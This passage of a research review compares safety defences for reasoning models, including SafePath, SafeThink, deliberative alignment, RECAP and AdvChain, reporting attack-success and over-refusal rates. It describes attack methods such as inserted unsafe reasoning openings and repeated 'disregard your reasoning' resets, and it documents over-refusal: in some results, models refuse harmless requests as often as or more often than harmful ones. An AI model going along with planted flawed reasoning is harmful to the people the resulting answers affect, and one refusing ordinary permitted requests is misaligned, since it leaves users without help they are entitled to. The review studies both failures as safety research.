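| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 86.9 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 11.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 38.0 / 43.5 | 32.5 / 44.9 | 30.7 / 49.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 31.9 / 71.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 29.8 / 42.7 | 21.3 / 49.2 | 22.5 / 48.8 |

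Every defence that lowered attack success on a model also raised over-refusal on that model. PSR had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B, and it made GPT-OSS-20B slightly more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests.

With SafePath, Olmo-3-7B-Think's attack success fell by 40 points and its over-refusal rose by 28, so the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests grew from 8 points to 20. Phi-4-Reasoning's gap fell from 14 points to −4, so it refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

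If a model starts out refusing very little, a general rise in caution can widen this gap without improving the model's judgment. *d*′, a measure from signal detection theory, can separate the two effects under the assumption that harmful and harmless requests produce bell-shaped distributions of "refusal strength" with equal widths. Calculated from the published rates, *d*′ rises from 0.26 to 0.53 for Olmo and falls from 0.36 to −0.11 for Phi. SafePath therefore seems to have made Olmo somewhat better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, while also making it refuse many more harmless ones, and to have made Phi much worse at telling them apart. Ri and colleagues' description of a shift toward over-refusal fits Phi better than it fits Olmo.

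Oddly, all three methods left Phi's over-refusal between 70.4% and 71.9%, even though they work very differently and PSR adds no safety text to the trace. Perhaps almost any interference makes Phi more cautious by about the same amount. Or the three implementations may share some detail, such as how they start or restart the thinking, that changes the model's behaviour. Interrupting the model in the same way but inserting neutral text would help distinguish these explanations.

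The implementations also differ from the original methods. For example, Ri and colleagues allowed SafeRemind up to three reminders per trace, while the original default is one. In Kim and colleagues' tests, increasing the limit from one to four raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 19.2% to 24.4%. The extra reminders could therefore account for part of the over-refusal in the re-test, but the default of one had already more than quadrupled over-refusal.

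### Fewer changes of stance

Ri and colleagues also counted how often the traces switched between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. For each of the three defences on each of the four models, they compared the total number of switches and the number that significantly affected the response. The counts fell in 22 of the 24 comparisons. With SafePath, Olmo's switches fell from 1.43 to 0.56 per trace, and those that significantly affected the response fell from 0.19 to 0.03.

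They conclude that the defences suppress the little deliberation there was. Fewer switches aren't necessarily a loss, because a model that recognises a harmful request at once has no reason to switch. But a reminder that turned a compliant trace toward refusal halfway through would create a switch that mattered, and such switches mostly became rarer. The defences therefore seem to work mainly by making the model cautious early in the trace, and only occasionally by reversing a trace that has started toward compliance.

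### Whether SafeThink avoids the tradeoff

Ghosal and colleagues report no test of how often SafeThink makes models refuse harmless requests. They measure usefulness only on MathVista, and a guard model is unlikely to flag mathematics problems as unsafe. A question about how to kill a computer process would be a much better test. Even on MathVista, a stricter threshold of 0.3 reduced LlamaV-o1's accuracy from 64.7% to 60.5%, which the researchers attribute to unnecessary corrections. At the normal threshold, false alarms could be common on requests that only sound dangerous.

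There is still some reason to expect SafeThink to do better than the defences in the re-test, because a separate model decides when to intervene. As an invented example, suppose the phrase would make a model refuse 90% of harmful requests and 50% of harmless ones if it appeared in every trace. If the guard model triggered it on only 80% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, the model would refuse about 72% and 5% instead. The guard model might trigger it far more often on the over-refusal benchmarks, though, because they contain requests written to set off false alarms. Any improvement would come largely from the guard model's judgment, so it would not show that the reasoning model had become better at deliberating.

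Ri and colleagues did not test SafeThink. They used text-only models and hard text prompts, while the SafeThink tests used attacks involving images on models that reasoning training may have made less safe. The SafeThink phrase also came from unsafe traces on samples of the same four benchmarks, which may have given it a small advantage on them.

SafePath is the only method that appears in all three sets of experiments, and its effect varied widely between them. Its opening phrase cut the distilled Llama model's harmfulness on direct requests by about three quarters. On the six multimodal models, it lowered average attack success on JailbreakV-28K only from 44.0% to 31.8%. In the re-test, the reduction ranged from 4 points for GPT-OSS-20B to 40 for Olmo. A correction's results on one group of models are therefore a poor guide to its effect on another, and SafeThink's low attack success rates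 so far come only from multimodal models.

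## Training models to recover from a bad start

A reminder or a guard model is needed every time the reasoning model answers. Training could make this unnecessary by teaching the reasoning model to abandon a harmful plan by itself. Most safety training gives the model good reasoning to copy, but two recent methods, RECAP and AdvChain, start it from bad reasoning and teach it to recover. Their developers report far fewer harmful answers with little or no added over-refusal. Ri and colleagues tested six other training methods on harder prompts, and none of them reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal.

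### Teaching a model the rules

Deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for its o-series models, came first. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes earlier failures to chat models having to answer immediately and having to infer the safety rules from labelled examples without ever reading the rules.

OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. In the first stage of safety training, researchers gave the model a prompt and the relevant safety policy and had it write a trace and a response. A reward model with access to the policy filtered the results. The researchers then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples. The traces still cited rules that the prompts no longer contained, so the model had to learn the rules. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the same reward model scored the model's outputs.

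In OpenAI's main example, a user writes a request in a simple letter-substitution code. The o1 model decodes it in its trace, works out that the user wants to evade the police, considers the policy and refuses. The reasoning plausibly matters here because the harm is hard to see until the model has decoded the text.

OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time at resisting jailbreaks of StrongREJECT requests and at answering the harmless questions in XSTest. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

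OpenAI also used deliberative alignment on the open GPT-OSS models, which outside researchers could examine more closely. The results are mixed. On contested prompts, GPT-OSS-20B settled on an outcome more gradually than a distilled model did, and its changes of stance affected the response more often than those of the other three models Ri and colleagues tested. But a probe on its first thinking token predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.94 across harmful and harmless prompts combined.

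GPT-OSS-20B's over-refusal rate also depends heavily on the benchmark. The model refused 58.1% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 7.9% of those in XSTest, which OpenAI had used for o1. A model can therefore look well calibrated on XSTest and still refuse most of the prompts in a harder set.

### What students keep from their base models

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried a similar method with open models. Seven reasoning models served as teachers and wrote traces with access to the safety policies. Six chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters learned from those traces without access to the policies.

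A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. The students also responded inconsistently to the same prompt. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, students responded safely more than half the time to many of the requests they had failed on a single attempt.

The researchers then compared each student with the chat model it had started from. Unsafe responses were closer to the original model's behaviour, both in the predicted tokens and in the hidden states. This suggested filtering them out by sampling eight responses and keeping the one whose final hidden state least resembles the original model's. On average, this cut attack success by 28.2% to 35.4% in relative terms, depending on the benchmark. Choosing at random made almost no difference. The method still worked after reinforcement learning, with reductions of 21.9% to 48.0%.

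Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that unsafe behaviour survives from the original model even when the student has learned to reason like its teacher. Training may instead have changed the students' refusals more than anything else. Any answer that complies would then look more like the original model's, and the filter would just favour refusals. Testing the students on harmless requests that sound dangerous would help separate these explanations, but Pathmanathan and Huang measured usefulness only on mathematics and general knowledge questions, where scores fell by 7.6% and 11.4%.

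These students copied reasoning from other models, whereas OpenAI's model learned from traces it had written itself. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from imitation rather than from deliberative alignment itself.

### How RECAP trains recovery

A model trained only to copy good traces gets no practice at continuing from a bad one. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides some practice, but only from the bad starts the model happens to write. Peng and colleagues found that models tend to follow openings they did not write, and then developed RECAP, which deliberately supplies bad starts during training.

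The researchers' main training set had 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts of a kind that models often refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For half of the harmful and harmless prompts, they inserted up to 500 words of flawed reasoning at the start of the trace. The mathematics problems had no inserted text.

The inserted reasoning always led toward the wrong response. For harmful prompts, it came from the distilled Qwen 7B model, which has weak safety training, and the researchers used Llama Guard to help select unsafe traces. For harmless prompts, it came from a version of the same model that they had made overly cautious. In one published example, a user asks how to kill a Python process, and the inserted reasoning begins with the claim that the question is unsafe. The model being trained has to continue from there, and it earns a high reward only if its final response is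 helpful.

For each prompt, the model writes 16 continuations. Each gets a reward *R* based on the request and the final response, so the reward doesn't depend on how the trace looks. RECAP then compares each reward with the others in its group:

*A* = (*R* − average *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

Suppose 4 of the 16 continuations of a harmful prompt end in refusals worth 1, and the other 12 end in harmful answers worth 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A* is about 1.7 for the refusals and −0.6 for the harmful answers. (In the main experiments, the safety reward was a continuous score from a guard model, but the principle is the same.)

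Training then maximises, in simplified form,

*J* = average over tokens *t* > ℓ of min[*r*_t *A*, clip(*r*_t, 0.8, 1.28) *A*]

Here ℓ is the length of the inserted text, or 0 if there is none. The ratio *r*_t is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. Raising *J* makes tokens from good continuations more likely and tokens from bad ones less likely. Clipping *r*_t to between 0.8 and 1.28 keeps any single update from changing the model too much.

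Because the average covers only tokens after ℓ, the model never learns to write the flawed reasoning. Mao and colleagues had found that Qwen3-8B stayed considerably less safe when its training also included the flawed part of its traces.

Under this formula, RECAP works only if the model already recovers some of the time. If all 16 continuations fail equally badly, there is nothing to reinforce, and RECAP discards prompts where every reward is zero. The distilled Llama model met this requirement, since before training it gave safe responses to 45% of StrongREJECT requests after an unsafe opening.

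### Safety without more over-refusal

Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO, the ordinary reinforcement learning method RECAP builds on, using the same training prompts for all three. The table gives results for the distilled Llama 8B model. The first four columns show the percentage of responses judged safe, and the last two show the percentage judged helpful when the prompts were harmless.

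| Training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT with unsafe opening | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS | XSTest, harmless | FORTRESS, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.83 | 45.05 | 24.40 | 60.83 | 90.40 | 90.00 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.48 | 57.51 | 71.60 | 74.25 | 80.00 | 82.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.81 | 79.23 | 72.90 | 68.86 | 78.00 | 82.80 |
| RECAP | 99.68 | 98.70 | 88.75 | 86.84 | 91.87 | 91.80 |

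RECAP's largest gain over ordinary reinforcement learning is after unsafe openings, as one would expect, since it trains on them. The WildJailbreak and FORTRESS results are more impressive because those tests had no inserted reasoning. Three human annotators also judged 250 sampled responses from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. They rated 92.8% of the RECAP responses safe, compared with 82.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning, so the improvement doesn't depend on one automatic judge.

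On harmless prompts, ordinary reinforcement learning made the Llama model noticeably less helpful, but RECAP did not. RECAP's gains over the untrained model on these prompts were less than two points, so it mostly avoided adding over-refusal and did little to reduce what the model already had. In the distilled Qwen 14B model, ordinary training did not increase over-refusal on XSTest, and RECAP had the same score of 96.8.

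Models trained with RECAP learned to do more than recognise one model's writing. The unsafe openings in the tests came from a different Qwen model than those in training. In a further experiment, Qwen3-4B did about equally well whether its training openings came from a Qwen model or a Llama model.

### Which openings teach the most

In smaller experiments, Peng and colleagues varied the inserted text. They used only the safety and over-refusal prompts, and inserted reasoning only into the harmful ones.

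The model learned less when trained with safe openings than with no openings. If the supplied reasoning already leads to a refusal, the model can earn the reward by continuing it. Most of the 16 continuations probably succeed, so there is little difference between them to learn from. The model also gets little practice at starting a safe trace itself.

As the share of harmful training prompts with flawed openings increased, the model's safety first rose, then fell. When every harmful prompt had a flawed opening, the model was less safe than at intermediate shares, though still safer than with none. In that case, it had no training in starting its own reasoning about a harmful request. Larger shares also made the model less helpful on harmless prompts, and a share of one half gave the best balance between safety and helpfulness.

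The length of the supplied openings showed a similar pattern. Safety generally improved as they grew from 100 to 500 words, but safety and helpfulness both declined at 700. RECAP therefore seems to need a mix of supplied and natural starts, with the supplied ones long enough to mislead the model but short enough to let it recover.

### When the model does none of the thinking

The obvious explanation for these results is that RECAP teaches the model to notice flawed reasoning and change course. The traces contain some evidence for this. On ordinary WildJailbreak prompts, RECAP models reflected on their own reasoning in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. After an unsafe opening, 68.9% of first reflections came later than the first quarter of the model's own text, and 12.0% came in the last quarter.

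Late reflections suggest that the opening hadn't settled everything, but a reflection in the text doesn't necessarily change the outcome. Ri and colleagues found that most changes of stance in other models had no detectable effect. Peng and colleagues did not resample responses before and after each reflection to test whether it changed the outcome.

In one stress test that addresses this more directly, they replaced the whole trace with flawed reasoning, closed it with the end-of-thinking marker and had the model write only the final response. On StrongREJECT, the Llama model trained with RECAP still gave safe responses 98.08% of the time, compared with 70.29% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For the Qwen 14B model, the figures were 96.49% and 73.48%.

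The model had written none of the thinking, so reflection in the trace can't explain these results. The protection must come from how the model processes the request and the finished trace when it writes the response. (It might have reconsidered in the response itself, since nothing prevented it from reasoning there.)

The scores also suggest that the RECAP model's own thinking added little to its safety on these requests, while the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning benefited more from thinking. When the RECAP model could continue its reasoning after an unsafe opening, it was safe 98.70% of the time, only 0.62 points more than when it could not think at all, or about 2 of the 313 requests. For the ordinary model, the difference was 8.94 points, or about 28 requests. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different sampling settings.

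This makes sense because RECAP bases rewards on the final response, and training adjusts the tokens in both the trace and the response. A model can earn the reward by correcting its reasoning or by refusing in spite of it, and the training doesn't distinguish between the two.

It is less clear what the model learned to do when it writes the response. It may check whether the reasoning in the trace is sound, or it may judge the request itself and give the trace little weight. In the second case, the trace would be a poor guide to why the model refused. Researchers could test this by giving the model borderline requests with complete traces, some with good reasons to help and others with good reasons to refuse. The response should follow the trace if the model checks the reasoning, and should differ little between the two kinds of trace if it mainly judges the request.

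The stress test also used only harmful requests. Repeating it with harmless requests, and replacing the whole trace with needlessly cautious reasoning, would show whether the model can override bad reasoning that favors either complying or refusing, or has only learned to refuse after a suspicious trace.

In another test, an attacker repeatedly told the model to disregard its reasoning and start again from the same flawed opening. After three rounds, the RECAP model was still safe 97.44% of the time, compared with 69.65% for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This would be expected if most of the protection lies in the final response, because resetting the reasoning leaves that stage intact.

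### Traces that contain their own correction

In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also train models on flawed reasoning, but their training examples include the recovery. They argue that small errors in a trace grow as it continues, which they call the snowball effect. GPT-4o rated each step of a trace from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). In traces that began safely and led to harmful answers, the average rating rose from below 1.5 to above 4 in many of the final steps.

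This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers had selected traces with safe beginnings and harmful endings, so the ratings almost had to rise. The ratings show roughly when the text became harmful, but they can't show that an early mistake caused the later ones.

The training set has 1,000 examples. For 800 of them, a stronger model took a safe trace for a harmful request and inserted the start of a justification for helping, then a passage that corrects the mistake and returns to refusal. For the request about the sleeping brother's phone, the inserted text might start with the assumption that the brother wouldn't mind, followed by the correction that nothing in the request suggests this. The other 200 examples are harmless requests with traces that start with reasons to refuse, then correct the false alarm and end with the model helping.

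To test recovery, Zhu and colleagues took 150 traces in which the distilled Qwen 7B model had refused, added a turn toward compliance and had each model continue. The table compares AdvChain with STAR-1, which uses 1,000 traces without such errors, and RealSafe-R1, which uses 15,000 safety traces:

| Training of the distilled Qwen 7B model | Attack success after altered reasoning | Over-refusal on XSTest |
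|---|---|---|
| None | 74.67% | 16.80% |
| STAR-1 | 54.67% | 42.00% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 14.67% | 66.40% |
| AdvChain | 9.33% | 18.00% |

AdvChain gave the lowest attack success and barely increased over-refusal. Its mathematics and programming scores stayed within about two points of the original model's. The attack closely resembles AdvChain's training examples, which probably helped, but AdvChain also reduced attack success on harmful WildJailbreak prompts from 26.0% to 9.0%.

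The comparison with STAR-1 doesn't show that the corrections reduced over-refusal. STAR-1's 1,000 prompts are harmful, while a fifth of AdvChain's are harmless. Training on helpful answers to harmless requests could alone have made the model less cautious. When the researchers changed the mixture, more harmful examples reduced attack success and more harmless ones reduced over-refusal. Both effects would also occur without any inserted errors. A better control would train on AdvChain's 1,000 prompts with the errors and corrections removed. RECAP's baselines are more informative because they used the same prompts as RECAP.

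AdvChain also differs from RECAP in that it trains on the whole trace, including the passage that argues for complying, so the model may learn to write that argument as well as the correction. Training only on the text from the correction onward would avoid this, and Mao and colleagues' result suggests it might work better.

### Six training methods on harder prompts

Ri and colleagues tested six other methods on the four models from their earlier experiments. Four of the methods, STAR-1, SafeKey, R1-ACT and ThinkSafe, rely on supervised fine-tuning. SafeKey builds on STAR-1 with training that focuses on the sentence where a trace turns toward a safe answer. R1-ACT adds an explicit assessment of harm to the trace, and ThinkSafe trains a model on its own safe traces. The other two methods add a further training stage. RAPO rewards safety reasoning that suits the level of risk, and STAIR repeatedly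 trains the model to prefer safer reasoning.

The table shows attack success first and over-refusal second, in percent, for three of the models:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| SafeKey | 56.3 / 28.0 | 52.7 / 33.5 | 71.0 / 19.4 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 / 37.8 | 53.5 / 39.2 | 54.6 / 46.7 |
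| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |
| STAIR | 53.8 / 45.3 | 47.5 / 38.8 | 26.4 / 68.6 |

No method lowered both the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate on any model, including Olmo-3-7B-Think, and some raised both. In a typical tradeoff, ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate by 56 points but raised its over-refusal rate by 39.

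The safety methods STAR-1 and SafeKey made GPT-OSS-20B much more compliant with harmful requests, although they made more permissive models safer. GPT-OSS-20B already had extensive safety training, and perhaps learning to imitate unfamiliar traces disrupted its policy-based reasoning.

As with SafePath on Olmo, a method can improve either attack success or over-refusal, worsen the other, and still make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. ThinkSafe raised Qwen3-8B's *d*′, which measures this ability, from 0.43 to 0.63, while STAIR reduced it to 0.02. The largest gain was for RAPO on Olmo, where *d*′ rose from 0.26 to 0.93 as attack success fell from 70.6% to 17.7% and over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.9%. Some of this gain may reflect familiarity with the test, because RAPO trains on 300 WildJailbreak prompts, and other prompts from that dataset make up 80% of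 the harmful test set.

Ri and colleagues also tested whether training made the thinking matter more to the outcome. After training with ThinkSafe and STAIR, which use the model's own traces, the probe could predict the outcome at the first thinking token about as well as before, and there were fewer meaningful switches in stance. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use traces from elsewhere, lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average. These two methods also reduced the total number of switches, but the number that affected the response stayed about the same.

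The lower AUROC could mean that the trace had more influence on the outcome in those models, or only that training made their hidden states harder to read. An increase in meaningful switches would have supported the first explanation, but neither group of methods produced one consistently.

### Whether RECAP is an exception

RECAP and AdvChain were not among the six methods, so their results don't directly contradict the re-test. The over-refusal tests also differed, with Peng and colleagues using XSTest and the harmless prompts from FORTRESS, and Ri and colleagues using OR-Bench-Hard, FalseReject and CoCoNot. All four of Ri and colleagues' models refused far fewer XSTest prompts than OR-Bench prompts. Phi-4-Reasoning, for example, refused 11.1% of XSTest prompts and 45.8% of OR-Bench prompts. A score of 91.87 on XSTest is therefore weak evidence of how often a RECAP model would refuse harder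 harmless requests.

But XSTest is hard enough to detect a problem. STAR-1 lowered the distilled Llama model's score from 90.4 to 78.4, and ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 78.0. Qwen3-4B scored 72.1 after ordinary reinforcement learning and about 91 with RECAP. If RECAP had caused a broad shift toward caution like those in the re-test, some of it should have appeared in the XSTest scores.

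If we count every safe response to a harmful prompt and every unhelpful response to a harmless one as a refusal, the two FORTRESS columns give a rough *d*′ for the distilled Llama model of 1.56 before training, 1.44 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.51 after RECAP. Ordinary training thus fits the pattern that Ri and colleagues describe, in which a model becomes more cautious but no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. RECAP appears to have made the model better at telling them apart.

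The choice of model could still explain part of RECAP's success. The distilled models had little safety training, which left a lot of room for improvement, and the GPT-OSS-20B results show that a method can transfer badly to a model that already has its own way of refusing. The Qwen3-4B results are some evidence that RECAP works beyond the DeepSeek-distilled models, but nobody has reported results for RECAP on a model trained with deliberative alignment. Running RECAP on GPT-OSS-20B with the harder harmless prompts would test both concerns.
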